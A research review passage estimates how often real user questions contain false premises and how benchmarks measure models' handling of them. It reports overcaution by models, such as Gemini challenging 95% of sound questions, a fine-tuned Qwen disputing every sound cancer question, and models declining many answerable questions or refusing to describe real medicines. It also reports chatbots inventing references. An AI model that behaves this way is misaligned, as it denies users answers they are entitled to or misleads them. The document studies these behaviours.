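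If every false premise is also unverified, the two estimates suggest that only about one unverified premise in seven is false. A model that treats a lack of support on the page as proof of an error would be wrong most of the time. That one-in-seven probability is below even the 0.2 threshold that applies when missing a false premise is four times as bad as challenging a true one. In most of these cases, the model should reply that it can't verify the premise from the page.

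The relevant base rate thus depends on where the model gets its information. For a system that must answer from one supplied document, Kim and colleagues' 11% is a guide to how often that document will fail to support the question. For a model that answers from general knowledge or searches the web, and must decide whether to tell users they are mistaken, the 1.5% estimate is closer to the relevant rate.

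Neither team found the judgements easy. Kim and colleagues report a Cohen's kappa of 0.586 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance). If the two judges flagged about equally many questions, that kappa and the 30 questions both flagged imply that they disagreed on about 20 others. Counting every question that either judge flagged would have raised the total from 30 to about 50 out of 100, and the share of all questions from 11% to about 18%.

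Asai and Choi initially agreed on roughly 70% of the questions they both labelled. After discussing the first 100, they agreed on more than 90% of new ones, and they labelled the remaining 350 individually. That is good agreement across six categories, but it is less reassuring for a category with only 3% of the questions. If they had missed a false premise in just 2% of the other 436 questions, the true number would be about 23 instead of 14, or 5% of the unanswerable questions.

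### How the 21% lost its denominator

The 21% estimate is a share of unanswerable questions, but later work sometimes presents it as a share of all questions. Wang and colleagues do this when they compare their own estimate of 13%, from chatbot questions, with earlier figures. They list 21% for Kim and colleagues' natural questions beside the 25% that Yu and colleagues found on a forum, which is a share of all the forum questions in that dataset. This makes 13% look low. As a share of all questions, the figure from Natural Questions is about 11% for unverified premises and 1.5% for false ones, both lower than 13%.

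The slip did not affect Wang and colleagues' own results, but a developer who took 21% as the base rate for a search tool would end up with a model that challenges questions far too readily. If an unnecessary challenge is as bad as a missed false premise, the model should challenge when the likelihood ratio exceeds 3.8 at a base rate of 21%, 8 at 11%, and 66 at 1.5%.

Kim and colleagues' paper also contains a second 21%, which adds to the risk of confusion. In another 21 of their 100 questions, they thought a failed presupposition might be part of the explanation. Few people would say that one of these, "what kind of vw jetta do i have", has a false premise. A search engine cannot answer it because it has no information about who is asking.

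*Pregnant Questions* (Srikanth, Sarkar et al., 2023) reports a similar-looking number from the same dataset, but its denominator is beliefs. Health experts wrote down what people asking about pregnancy and infant care might believe. The researchers used GPT-3.5 to consolidate their notes, and other experts judged whether each belief was true, false or subjective. For 100 questions from Natural Questions, this produced 452 beliefs, of which 20.1% were false or subjective.

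The 20% figure is a percentage of beliefs, and each question had between four and five of them. If the false and subjective beliefs were spread randomly across the questions, about 64% of questions would have at least one. But many of these beliefs are not premises. For "What causes a rupture in the amniotic sac?", the experts listed the belief that there may be ways to prevent an early rupture, and labelled it false or uncertain. A model can answer the question whether or not that belief is true, so it has no reason to abstain, though a helpful reply might address the belief in passing. Neither 20% nor 64% is therefore a suitable base rate for challenging a question.

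### Questions in other languages

Asai and Choi also examined TyDi QA, a dataset of questions that native speakers of 11 languages wrote without knowing the answers. The questions are not search queries, but annotators looked for answers on Wikipedia pages in much the same way and found about 60% of the questions unanswerable. For each of five languages, a native speaker searched for answers in that language and in English, then sorted the questions into the same six categories.

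| Language | Unanswerable questions examined | Share with a false premise | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 50 | 6% | 2% to 16% |
| Japanese | 100 | 4% | 2% to 10% |
| Korean | 100 | 0% | 0% to 4% |
| Russian | 50 | 0% | 0% to 7% |
| Telugu | 50 | 0% | 0% to 7% |

The differences between languages rest on only three questions in Bengali and four in Japanese. They may also reflect differences between annotators, since each language had its own. Across both languages, 7 of the 350 unanswerable questions (2%) had a false premise, or a little over 1% of all questions. This is close to the result for English and suggests that the low figure is not peculiar to Google's filtering. The questions are still not a random sample of what people ask, because writers produced them for a dataset.

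Some premises were also harder to check in languages with less material online. One Bengali question asked for the name of the father of Abdus Sattar Khan, a Bangladeshi space researcher, but the annotator could find no document that gave it. The premise is true, since Khan had a father, but a system that treated missing evidence as a sign of a false premise might challenge the question. Such a system would probably wrongly challenge more questions in Bengali or Telugu than in English, even if false premises were equally common in all three.

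### Suggested questions about medicines

*What Patients Really Ask* (Xiong, Jia and colleagues, 2026) found a much higher rate among medical questions. The data came from "People Also Ask", a box in Google's search results that suggests related questions, where clicking on one reveals more. The researchers started with the 200 most commonly prescribed medicines in the United States, which gave them 202 searches once they included both generic and brand names. For each search, they opened a random suggested question, then a random one of the newly revealed questions, and so on to a depth of at most ten. They did this twice per search and collected 4,012 unique questions.

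OpenAI's GPT-5 then sorted the questions into three types. It labelled 646 of them (16.1%) as having a false presupposition, such as "Why is metformin banned in the US?" (the diabetes drug is not banned). Another 302 (7.5%) had no false presupposition but suggested that the asker might do something dangerous, such as "Can humans take trazodone for dogs?" The remaining 3,064 were benign. The dangerous questions may call for a careful reply, but they should not count toward the base rate of false premises.

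With so many questions, sampling error is only about one percentage point either way, or somewhat more because questions on the same path resemble each other. Labeling errors matter more. GPT-5 agreed with human labels 75% of the time on a separate set of about 60 questions. When the researchers gave the same instructions to a smaller model, GPT-5-mini, it confirmed only 359 of the 646 false presuppositions. Counting only the questions that both models flagged would lower the rate from 16.1% to 8.9%. The true rate could be even lower, since two models from the same company with the same instructions may make the same mistakes.

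The instructions were also broad. They told GPT-5 that a question with a superlative assumes there is a single best or worst option, so "What is the best medication for anxiety?" counts as having a false presupposition. Most people who ask this would be happy with an explanation of the main options, and a doctor would hardly consider it a mistake. The examples are also hard to reconcile, since the instructions list "Why is gabapentin bad?" as an incorrect assumption and "What is bad about clonazepam?" as a well-formed question. Other cases are clear, such as "What infections cause bipolar?", which presupposes that some infection does. A developer who wants to know how often a model should correct its users would need to count these clear cases separately from the superlatives.

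The 4,012 questions are also a list of different suggestions, not a sample of searches, so each question counts once no matter how many people ask it. If people asked the average sound question three times as often as the average false-premise question, false-premise questions would make up 16.1% of the list but only 6% of searches. If false-premise questions were more popular, their share of searches would be above 16.1%. Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that the feature reflects aggregated search behaviour instead of questions taken directly from patients. Their random path also reached questions many clicks deep, which few real users would see.

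### Whether one false premise predicts another

False presuppositions were more common when the previous question on the path also had one (23.5%) than when it did not (14.9%), a difference far too large to be due to chance. The odds of a false presupposition were also between 1.4 and 3.4 times as high when every earlier question on the path had one as when none did.

Xiong and colleagues describe this as faulty questions propagating through a sequence of searches. But a program chose the questions at random, so the result shows how Google groups its suggestions, not how a person's mistaken beliefs develop. Someone who opens a question about why metformin is banned may well see another about why doctors no longer prescribe it. The labels could also contribute to this pattern, because every suggestion in a run of "What is the best..." questions would count as faulty under the same instruction.

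If real conversations follow a similar pattern, a model could use the previous question as evidence about whether the current one has a false presupposition. If challenging a true premise and accepting a false one are equally bad, the model would need a likelihood ratio of 5.7 to justify a challenge after a question without a false presupposition, and 3.3 after a question with one. Relative to the overall rate, a false presupposition in the previous question is modest evidence, with a likelihood ratio of about 1.6, so it would justify a challenge only when the model already had fairly strong evidence against the premise.

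### How models answered the medical questions

The researchers put the 359 questions that both models had flagged to ten language models, without instructing them to look for errors. GPT-5 handled the false presupposition correctly in 91% of them, followed by Google's medical model MedGemma 27B with 89%, GPT-4o with 86% and Claude Haiku 4.5 with 84%. The other six models, all with openly available weights, scored between 16% and 51%. The three of those six built for medicine did worse than the three general-purpose Llama models. Asked about "the 60 second trick to lower blood pressure", MedGemma described it as a real technique that health professionals often use. GPT-5 replied that there is no magic trick, but that a minute of slow breathing can lower blood pressure slightly and briefly.

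GPT-5's score may be too high, because GPT-5 also helped select the questions and graded all the answers. Its grades matched human judgements 85% of the time. The grading was lenient on questions with superlatives, because a reply that listed several options counted as rejecting the idea of a single best one, even if the reply pointed out no mistake.

Xiong and colleagues did not test the models on the benign questions, so their scores measure misses but not false challenges. With its score of 91%, GPT-5 would miss about 32 of the 359 false presuppositions. If it also challenged 1% of the 3,064 benign questions, it would make about 31 false challenges, almost as many as its misses.

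## Counts from forums and chatbot logs

Researchers have found false premises in about 25% of questions on one Reddit forum and 13% of questions in one collection of chatbot conversations, compared with 11% or less of the search engine queries in Natural Questions. The forum and chatbot figures both depend heavily on who judged the questions and which questions the researchers left out.

### The forum count

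The forum is "Explain Like I'm Five" (ELI5), the source of the earlier questions about cement blocks and power plants. Yu and colleagues took questions posted between 2011 and 2019 and kept those where the question and its comments had enough upvotes. Annotators labelled 8,466 of these questions and found a false presupposition in 2,202 of them, or 26%, with chance variation of about one percentage point either way. The commonly quoted 25% is the rate among the newest questions, from the second half of 2019.

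The annotators relied on the most upvoted comment under each question instead of researching the facts themselves. They judged whether the comment pointed out a false presupposition and, if it did, wrote down the presupposition and the correction. Two annotators worked on each question independently, and others settled any disagreement. Yu and colleagues reasoned that the most upvoted comment is likely to be correct, since experts often write these comments and many readers have approved them. The votes also suggest that other users understood the question the same way the commenter did.

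This method makes the count depend on what commenters choose to correct. A question with a mistake in it counts as sound if the top comment answers it without mentioning the mistake, and a question can count as having a false presupposition because the comment corrects a minor detail. For example, someone asked how insects survive winter "when they have such a short lifespan", and the top comment pointed out that some insects live longer. That is true, but a model could reasonably answer the question without challenging it.

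Minor exceptions like this made up only 2 of the 50 questions labelled as having false presuppositions that Yu and colleagues sorted by type. In 15, the asker was wrong about what something does, such as whether light bounces off objects. Another 11 involved a false property, and 11 involved a false relationship between facts, usually cause and effect. For example, one person asked why modern technology cannot reproduce Roman concrete, and someone replied that the obstacle was the lost recipe, not the technology. A checker that only confirmed that Roman concrete existed would miss this error. The remaining 11 were seven false statements within the question, three false claims of existence, and one labelling error with no false presupposition.

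The upvote filter could bias the rate in either direction. A question based on a common misconception may attract votes because many readers share it, while one based on an obvious mistake may attract none. If false-premise questions were twice as likely as sound ones to pass the filter, they would make up about 15% of questions before filtering. If they were half as likely to pass, the share would be about 41%. The annotators also dropped questions that were subjective, uninformative or too dependent on personal experience. Chatbots receive many such questions, so the forum rate would not apply to them even if forum and chatbot users had the same misconceptions.

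### Why another team found 10%

Xu, Li and Choi found a much lower rate on the same forum in *How Do We Answer Complex Questions* (2022). They were studying how people organise long answers and wanted to exclude those that rejected the question. Crowdworkers examined 1,035 forum answers and found that about 10% of them rejected a presupposition.

Their definition was narrower, counting an answer only if it focused on rejecting an assumption "without answering the question". For example, when someone asked why people can handle hotter foods as they get older, the reply began "I'm not sure I accept the premise" and described children who eat hot peppers. Yu and colleagues also counted partial rejections, and say this is why their figure is higher. In one of their examples, a user asked why fanning yourself feels cool if motion generates heat. The reply explained the cooling and added that a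 fan moves air too slowly to generate any heat from friction.

Xu and colleagues also excluded answers with fewer than three sentences or more than 15, which removed 42% of the forum answers. Because a flat denial can be very short, this may have removed a larger share of rejections than of ordinary answers. The crowdworkers had trouble agreeing on what counted as a rejection. Their Fleiss's kappa, a measure of agreement for more than two judges, was only 0.33 for this label across all the human-written answers.

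Xu and colleagues also looked at 100 answers from WebGPT, a dataset in which trained writers researched ELI5 questions on the web and wrote new answers. None of the 100 rejected a presupposition. If the true rate were 10%, the chance of finding none in 100 would be less than 1 in 30,000.

| Count | Sample | Who wrote the answers | What counts | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yu and colleagues | 8,466 questions | Forum users (top comment only) | Full or partial rejection | 26% |
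| Xu and colleagues, forum answers | 1,035 answers | Forum users | Rejection without an answer | 10% |
| Xu and colleagues, WebGPT answers | 100 answers | Trained writers using web search | Rejection without an answer | 0% |

The WebGPT questions may have been selected somewhat differently, but they came from the same forum, so some probably had false premises. People told to write an answer from web pages probably tend to answer the question as asked. Any count based on replies therefore partly measures how willing people were to object to a false premise.

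The lower forum rate, 10%, better suits a model that must either answer or challenge, because it covers questions where the correction replaced the answer. If an unnecessary challenge and a missed false premise are equally harmful, the likelihood ratio would have to exceed 9 for the model to challenge. The higher rate suits a model that can answer and correct in the same reply, as the commenter did with the fan. An unnecessary correction probably does less harm in that case, since the asker still gets an answer.

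### Disputed labels

Yu and colleagues tested how much people agree on these judgements without the comment. Two people labelled 186 questions by searching the web, and the researchers then examined 44 of the labelling errors.

| Reason for the error | Cases |
|---|---|
| The question was ambiguous, or it was unclear whether the asker made the assumption | 15 |
| Websites contradicted each other | 10 |
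| People could differ on whether the mistake was worth correcting | 4 |
| The person failed to find the evidence | 5 |
| The person made a labelling mistake | 5 |
| The official label was wrong | 5 |

The first three groups, 29 of the 44 cases, arguably had no single right label. For example, annotators disagreed on how to label a question about how executives can sit on the boards of several large companies at once. The top comment explained that boards meet only occasionally and leave daily business to the chief executive. The asker may have believed that directors run the company day to day, or may just have wondered how they find the time.

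Random labelling errors would inflate the measured rate, because sound questions outnumber false-premise ones. If annotators mislabelled 5% of each kind, the true rate would be about 23% instead of the measured 26%. Disagreement about what deserves a correction matters more, as the gap between 10% and 26% shows.

### Questions from experts

Experts also ask questions with false premises. Yu and colleagues also examined 50 questions classed as unanswerable in QASPER, a collection of questions that specialists in language processing asked about research papers in their own field. Two turned out to have answers. Of the other 48, 12 (25%) had a false presupposition. For example, one specialist asked how many annotators had taken part in a study that used none because its dataset was built automatically.

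The 25% is a share of unanswerable questions, so it isn't comparable to the forum rate, even though the two figures look the same and the paper's introduction presents them side by side. If a tenth of all questions were unanswerable and the rest were sound, the overall rate would be 2.5%. The sample is also small, with a 95% confidence interval of 15% to 39%. Yu and colleagues consider their figure a lower bound, because spotting these mistakes takes knowledge of the field and several experts would probably find more. They also expect higher rates among non-experts.

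### Questions to a chatbot

Only one team appears to have published a count from chatbot logs. Wang and colleagues used *WildChat* (2024), a collection of a million conversations between ChatGPT and people who received free access in return for sharing their chats. They drew 500 user messages at random from those that ended in a question mark. One researcher worked through these until 100 had a label, and about 13 of the 100 had a false premise, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 8% to 21%. If challenging a true premise is as bad as missing a false one, the likelihood ratio needed for a challenge is 11.5 at a frequency of 8% and 3.8 at 21%.

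A second person then labelled each of the 100 questions, and the two labels agreed 85% of the time. This agreement is weaker than it sounds, because if 13 questions were flagged in each round, random labelling at that rate would produce 77% agreement. The 15 disagreements would also mean that only five or six questions were flagged in both rounds and about 20 in at least one. The rate could therefore be anywhere from about 5% to 20% depending on how the researchers resolved disagreements, even before allowing for the small sample.

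The researcher skipped messages that were not real questions, were not in English, or could not be labelled without specialist knowledge. Leaving out specialist questions may have lowered the rate. For example, if the researcher skipped 20 of them and 30% had a false premise, including them would raise the total to 19 out of 120, or about 16%. Wang and colleagues warn that 13% may be too low for medicine and law, where people without training are more likely to be mistaken.

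WildChat's users were not typical either. Its chatbots ran on Hugging Face, a website for sharing machine-learning models. The Allen Institute for AI, which collected the data, describes the users as mostly developers or people connected to IT. Users didn't need an account, which *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026) suggests may have attracted people from countries where ChatGPT is banned and people who wanted to test the models with prohibited content. Heavy users are also more prominent in WildChat than in a random sample of conversations with Microsoft's Bing Copilot. WildChat's users may know more about software than most people, but it is hard to say whether they make fewer mistaken assumptions overall.

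A later version of the collection runs to July 2025, but a new count would have to deal with irregularities in the later data. *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) found huge spikes in daily conversations there and used only conversations from before September 2024, to exclude most of the activity that did not look like real conversation.

The 13% is also a share of questions, and much of what people send to a chatbot isn't a question. *WILDCLAIMS* (Joko, Amirshahi and colleagues, 2025) used GPT-4.1 to classify the user messages in 3,000 English WildChat conversations, excluding mathematics and coding. Only 33.5% sought information, while 18.8% asked for creative writing and 15.8% for editing. If 13% of the information-seeking messages had false premises and no others did, the share among all messages would be about 4%. A checker that screened every message would then need a likelihood ratio of about 22,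 instead of the 6.7 needed at 13%, if missed false premises and false alarms were equally bad. The real share may be higher than 4%, since a request for an advertisement can also wrongly assume that the product exists.

### How often the thing itself does not exist

No study of search, forum or chatbot logs appears to have counted non-existence questions. The best available estimate comes from Yu and colleagues' 50 examples, three of which (6%) contain a false claim of existence. Since 25% of forum questions have a false presupposition, this implies that 1.5% of all forum questions are non-existence questions. Sampling error alone gives a range of about 0.5% to 4%. The estimate for Natural Questions is also 1.5%, but it covers false premises of every kind.

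Even the 1.5% may overstate how often people ask about invented people or products. In Yu and colleagues' example, someone asked what takes up the 70 gigabytes that seem to be missing from a one-terabyte hard disk. Nothing does, because the gap comes from two different ways of counting bytes. The question is about nonexistent space on a real disk, so recognising an unfamiliar name would not help a model find the mistake.

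Wang and colleagues did not sort their 13 questions by type. If 6% of false premises in chatbot questions were also claims that something exists, about 0.8% of all questions would be about things that don't exist. This is little more than a guess, since it applies three forum examples to a different group of users. At that rate, if both kinds of error were equally bad, the model would need a likelihood ratio of more than 120 to tell a user that something does not exist.

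Zhao, Goyal and colleagues (2024) had the material for a better estimate in *WILDHALLUCINATIONS* but removed the cases they would have needed. To test what models know about the things real users mention, they used GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o to extract names from English WildChat messages and discarded names with more than one meaning. They then searched Google for each name, collected up to ten web pages, and removed broken links and pages behind paywalls. They deleted any name left with no pages from the dataset.

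This step was sensible for a benchmark that checks answers against web pages, but it also removed the names most likely to be invented. The number of deleted names would have been useful, although it would not have matched the number of things that do not exist. Some deleted names would have belonged to private individuals, characters in a user's own story or real things described only behind a paywall. Some invented names may have stayed in because a search engine can return pages about something similar.

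Missing information is weak evidence that something doesn't exist. Of the 7,917 names that Zhao and colleagues kept, which range from Nigeria to a driving school and a beer called Lunatic Fridge IPA, 52% had no Wikipedia page among their sources. If invented things never have a Wikipedia page and 52% of the real things users ask about don't have one either, the absence of a page has a likelihood ratio of only 1.9. That would raise the probability of non-existence from 1.5% to about 3%, so a model that challenged every name without a page would almost always be wrong.

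The benchmark also cannot measure how well models reject invented names. Claude 3 Haiku declined to describe 27% of the names, while Command R, which has access to web search, declined fewer than 1%. But the names had passed the web-page filter, so Haiku was mostly declining to describe real things.

### Requests for things that AI invented

The rate of non-existence questions may be rising because chatbots invent books, articles and archival records, which people then try to find. 404 Media's *Librarians Are Being Asked to Find AI-Hallucinated Books* reports that Eddie Kristan, a reference librarian, has received such requests since late 2022. The requests increased in the summer of 2025, after special editions of two American newspapers printed an AI-generated reading list that attributed made-up titles to real authors. Readers could pick up the false premise from that list without using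 a chatbot.

Other librarians report the same trend. WKAR's *Michigan librarians say they're being asked to find non-existent references* (2026) reports a growing number of requests in that state. A columnist for Information Today expected requests for non-existent articles to fall as more people learned of the problem, but found that they continued. The International Committee of the Red Cross, which runs a large historical archive, now lists invention by AI among the reasons staff may not find a document. Its *Important notice* says this is "increasingly" the explanation, but gives no numbers.

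The closest thing to a count is the Library of Virginia's estimate, reported by Vergano in *AI Slop Is Spurring Record Requests for Imaginary Journals*, that ChatGPT generates 15% of the reference questions the library receives by email. Only some of these include an invented citation, so 15% is not the rate of questions about sources that don't exist. It is not a reliable upper limit either, because people can also copy an invented citation into an email they write themselves, or misremember a title.

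A survey could provide better numbers. Edwards (2025) shared an invitation in *Call for Participation* for academic library staff to describe their experience with requests for "ghost" articles, meaning real-looking citations to works that don't exist. No results appear to be public yet.

Invented references are easier to count than the questions people ask about them. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers. They found a sharp rise in references to works that do not exist after language models came into wide use, and conservatively estimated that papers from 2025 alone contain 146,932 of them. These references are spread thinly across many papers, so a reader may find one in an otherwise sound bibliography. It is unknown how many readers then ask a librarian or a chatbot for the missing work.

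Invented references are also harder to detect than the fake names researchers often put in tests, because a chatbot produces plausible titles and may attach them to real authors. The made-up titles in the newspaper list are easier to handle than an invented letter in an archive, because once a librarian has checked a title, they can give the same answer to everyone else who asks for it. Sarah Falls of the Library of Virginia told Vergano that her staff find it much harder to prove that a unique record does not exist, and the library expects to limit the time it spends checking.

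A rise in these requests would change what a library's chatbot should conclude from a failed search. Suppose its catalogue search finds 90% of the real items people ask for and none of the invented ones. A failed search is then 10 times as likely for an invented item as for a real one. If 1.5% of requests are for invented items, the probability that a missing item does not exist is 13%, and the chatbot should say that it could not find the item. If that share rises to 10%, the probability rises to 53%. If the two possible errors are equally bad, that is just enough for the chatbot to say that the item probably does not exist.

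## Benchmark experiments: false premises caught against sound questions challenged

Researchers usually compare models on tests in which false premises are much more common than in the questions people ask. Estimates of the share of questions with a false premise range from about 1.5% to 26% for search, forum and chatbot questions, while the share in the main test sets ranges from 25% to 100%. The ranking of methods can therefore change with the mix of questions, even to the point where the first-place method comes last.

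### What the test sets contain

*Identifying and Answering Questions with False Assumptions* (Wang and Blanco, 2025) compares CREPE, (QA)² and FalseQA. CREPE, Yu and colleagues' collection of real forum questions, keeps the forum's own share of false premises, about 25%. (QA)² consists of real search queries, but half of its 602 questions have a false premise, many times the share in search. Crowdworkers made up the 4,730 questions in FalseQA, half of them with a false premise.

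Programs or language models produced the others. Syn-QA² takes facts from Wikidata, a public database, and swaps names to turn sound questions into false-premise ones, such as "Which year did Anne Frank give birth to Johann Wolfgang von Goethe?" For Cancer-Myth, a language model wrote questions around 994 common myths about cancer, and physicians checked them. *HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) includes a task in which every question is about something invented, and *PHANTOMBENCH* (Jung and Gonen, 2026) consists entirely of such questions.

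| Test set | Source of the questions | Share with a false premise |
|---|---|---|
| CREPE | Reddit forum | 25% |
| (QA)² | Search queries | 50% |
| FalseQA | Crowdworkers | 50% |
| Syn-QA² | Program using a database | 50% |
| Cancer-Myth | Language model, checked by physicians | About 80% |
| HalluLens, non-existence task | Invented names | 100% |
| PhantomBench | Invented terms and names | 100% of the concepts are invented |

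AbstentionBench has no directly comparable figure, because false-premise questions are only one of its six kinds. *Hallucinate Less by Thinking More* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026) lists four others: questions with unknown answers, subjective questions, questions that lack necessary context and questions with unclear intent. The sixth is questions whose answers have changed since the model's training data ended.

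If every question in a test has a false premise, a model can get a perfect score by answering "I don't know" to everything. Such a test counts misses but can't measure false challenges, so it can't distinguish a model that recognises false premises from one that objects to every question. Bang and colleagues found, for example, that Google's Gemma models refused to describe invented medicines, which counts as a success, but also refused to describe real ones.

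Other published scores have the same weakness. Arena, a site that compares AI models, ranks them by how often they clearly push back against nonsense questions written in real terminology, so a model that pushed back against everything would rank first. The charts in *Honesty & Hallucinations* show Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview rejecting 80.0% of false premises, compared with 76.0% for Claude Opus 4.6 and 56.7% for Claude Haiku 4.5. Without results on matching sound questions, we can't tell how much of the difference comes from better judgement and how much from a greater readiness to object.

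Bang and colleagues also gave their 13 models 5,000 answerable questions drawn from Wikipedia. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B did best on invented names, treating only 6.9% of them as real, but it declined to answer 56.8% of the answerable questions. GPT-4o treated 42.3% of the invented names as real and declined only 4.1% of the answerable questions. Across all 13 models, those that accepted fewer invented names generally declined more answerable questions (rank correlation of about 0.82).

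Declining can be the right choice, since many of the questions are obscure and the model might have answered wrongly. Suppose 15 of 1,000 questions are about invented things, as the 1.5% estimate for forum questions implies. At the rates above, Llama would accept about five fewer inventions than GPT-4o and give about 207 fewer correct answers and 312 fewer wrong ones. Llama's caution may well be worthwhile, but almost all of the benefit would come from avoiding wrong answers about real things.

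### PhantomBench and invented concepts

Jung and Gonen made their 62,411 concepts by recombining real ones. For 36,901 technical terms, they replaced half the words in a real term with words from other terms or with blends of two words. "Nuclear chemistry" became "entermolecule chemistry", in which the first word blends "enteric" and "macromolecule". The other 25,510 concepts are names of things such as festivals, elections and books, and join a common phrase to a rarer one, as in "Battle for Wagner". (The paper's text gives 25,890 names, which doesn't match its own table or total.)

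To check that a concept did not exist, they searched for its exact wording, in four styles of capitalisation, in Dolma, a collection of more than 2.3 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). They discarded every concept they found. A phrase's absence from Dolma is good evidence that it is not in use, but a new phrase can still make sense. One of the terms is "levamisole dermatitis", and levamisole is a real drug that can cause skin reactions. A model that explained the term as skin inflammation caused by levamisole would arguably have invented nothing, but the benchmark would still count its reply as an invention.

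Two people also rated a sample of the concepts. They rated the invented terms about as plausible as rare real ones but less specific, which may make the invented terms easier to spot. Neither difference was significant.

Jung and Gonen asked six widely used open models about all the concepts. On average, the models gave an invented answer 33.4% of the time when asked what a concept meant, and 16.2% of the time when asked whether it existed. "Does X exist?" is a sound question even if the answer is no, but "What does X mean?" assumes that X exists. The models therefore accepted a false claim of existence about twice as often when the question assumed it.

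*Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity* reports a similar effect with arithmetic problems. Its experiments kept the source text the same and varied only whether the question supplied the missing fact in a usable form. When the question supplied it, four models flagged the problem 8 to 30 percentage points less often. For example, a model asked how many settlements the Normans controlled will reply that the passage doesn't say. But if the question states that they controlled 12 settlements of 400 people, the model multiplies the two numbers.

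The presupposition explains only part of the result. Asking when something began also presupposes that it exists, but Llama 3.1 8B invented dates for only 0.9% of terms in a smaller sample, compared with meanings for 26.4%. Jung and Gonen suggest that invention is easier when a question has a wide range of plausible answers. Other models behaved differently. With little time to reason, OpenAI's GPT-OSS 20B wrongly confirmed that a term existed only 4% of the time, but it answered 73% of questions about where the thing was discovered or took place.

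Overall rates of invented answers ranged from 7.3% for Llama 3.1 8B to 73.3% for Gemma 3 12B. Even the low rates may be underestimates, because an automatic judge recorded only whether a model had abstained. A reply could count as an abstention if it accepted that the thing existed but said its date was unknown. Jung and Gonen read 64 of the abstentions and found invented or incorrect information about related things in 17% of them.

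They also tested eight models on common real concepts. Most abstained much more often on invented concepts than on real ones, so they could partly distinguish the two. But the models that did best on invented concepts, including Llama 3.1 8B, also tended to abstain more on real ones. This is consistent with Bang and colleagues' results, in which Llama 3.1 8B declined 83% of the answerable questions.

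The models treated rare concepts much like invented ones. Across 64 combinations of model, question type and concept type, abstention on invented concepts correlated at 0.76 with abstention on rare real concepts and at 0.32 with abstention on common ones. Jung and Gonen conclude that invented concepts can stand in for rare ones when researchers test how models handle unfamiliar subjects. This similarity makes a threshold harder to set, because one low enough to catch most invented concepts will probably also stop the model from answering many questions about real but obscure ones. Users probably ask about obscure things far more often than about things that don't exist.

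The effect of specialist training is hard to interpret from results on invented terms alone. MedGemma 4B, a medical version of a Gemma model, gave invented answers about made-up medical terms 47% of the time, compared with 90% for the general version. SaulLM 7B, a legal model, did worse than the general model it was built from, at 90% compared with 64%. MedGemma may have become better at recognising real medical terms, or just more cautious about all medical terms.

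### What happens when models look for false premises

Wang and colleagues measured both kinds of error on four test sets: CREPE, (QA)², Syn-QA² and a version of Cancer-Myth with equal numbers of false-premise and sound questions. They compared simply asking a model to answer with several ways of making it look for false premises:

- adding an instruction to identify any errors before answering
- asking first whether the question has a false premise, then requesting either a correction or an ordinary answer
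- listing the presuppositions, checking each one and replying according to the results
- using a program that repeatedly rewrites the instructions to raise the model's score, either on false-premise questions alone or on both kinds
- changing the model itself, through further training or by disabling some of its internal components

The experiments covered Gemini 3 Flash and four small open models from the Gemma, Llama, Qwen and OLMo families, though not every method was tested on every model. The models were given no outside text, a few retrieved passages or all the available passages. Gemini could also search the web in some runs.

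Gemini 3 Flash graded every reply from 1 to 5. On a false-premise question, ignoring the false premise scored 1 and clearly correcting it scored 5. On a sound question, disputing the premise scored 1 and answering normally scored 5. Voicing doubt without taking a position scored 3 on either kind. Three graduate students also graded a sample of replies to check Gemini's grading. For each student, Gemini matched the other two students' scores at least as well as that student did. The check left out Cancer-Myth, which requires medical knowledge.

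The score for sound questions measures false challenges but not general accuracy, so a fluent wrong answer can score 5 if it doesn't dispute the premise. Both scales run from 1 to 5, so by combining them, Wang and colleagues in effect treated a miss and a false challenge as equally bad.

They weighted the two scores by the 13% base rate from their sample of chatbot questions and found that direct answering was best on all four test sets. Asking first whether there was a false premise was worst. On Cancer-Myth without outside text, Gemini ignored 69% of false premises when it answered directly but challenged no sound questions. When asked first whether the premise was false, it clearly corrected 92% of false premises but challenged 95% of sound questions. With web search, the same method challenged only 1% of sound questions but missed 72% of false premises.

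Direct answering benefits from the low base rate of false premises. A model that never challenged a premise would score 1 on false-premise questions and 5 on sound ones, for a weighted score of 0.13 × 1 + 0.87 × 5 = 4.48. Gemini's direct answers on Syn-QA² without outside text score only slightly higher, at 4.57. The weighted score shows that most of the added checks do harm at this base rate, but it is a poor measure of how well a model handles false premises.

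The most extreme result came after further training, when Qwen2.5 7B challenged 100% of sound cancer questions. Wang and colleagues had trained it on false-premise questions about cancer but sound questions about general science, because the sound questions in Cancer-Myth have no reference answers. The model had probably learned to treat the subject of cancer as a sign of a false premise. When both kinds of training question came from the CREPE forum, the model challenged only 5% of sound questions but corrected only 19% of false premises.

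### The fault in the fact-checking step

To check presuppositions, a model must first list them and then judge whether each is true. To test the second step separately, Wang and colleagues gave the models presuppositions that the researchers already knew to be true or false. Gemini 3 Flash did best on Syn-QA² with web search, correctly rejecting 281 of 300 false presuppositions (93.7%) and accepting 229 of 300 true ones (76.3%). The small models were much worse at accepting true ones. Without outside text, Gemma 4 E4B rejected 98% of false presuppositions and 91% of true ones, so its verdicts were almost useless for telling them apart.

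More information did not always help. On Syn-QA², Gemini accepted 74% of the true presuppositions without outside text, 66% with every available passage, and 51% when it also reasoned before deciding. The prompt may have added to the models' tendency to reject claims they cannot verify, because it told them to answer only "true" or "false", with no option to say they were unsure.

*DeclineCraft* (2026), a benchmark for models that answer from retrieved text, includes questions about items that may be newer than the available sources. A model gets credit for abstaining if it admits it lacks the information, but not if it says the item does not exist, even if that was true when the sources were written. This scoring penalises the mistake ChatGPT made about Maduro's capture, whereas a test that counts every objection as an abstention would reward it.

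Even at Gemini's best, the value of a "false" verdict depends heavily on the base rate. If half of all presuppositions are false, the share of its "false" verdicts that are right is

0.5 × 0.937 / (0.5 × 0.937 + 0.5 × 0.237) = 80%

If 13% are false, the share is

0.13 × 0.937 / (0.13 × 0.937 + 0.87 × 0.237) = 37%

In 1,000 presuppositions at the lower rate, Gemini would correctly reject about 122 and wrongly reject about 206.

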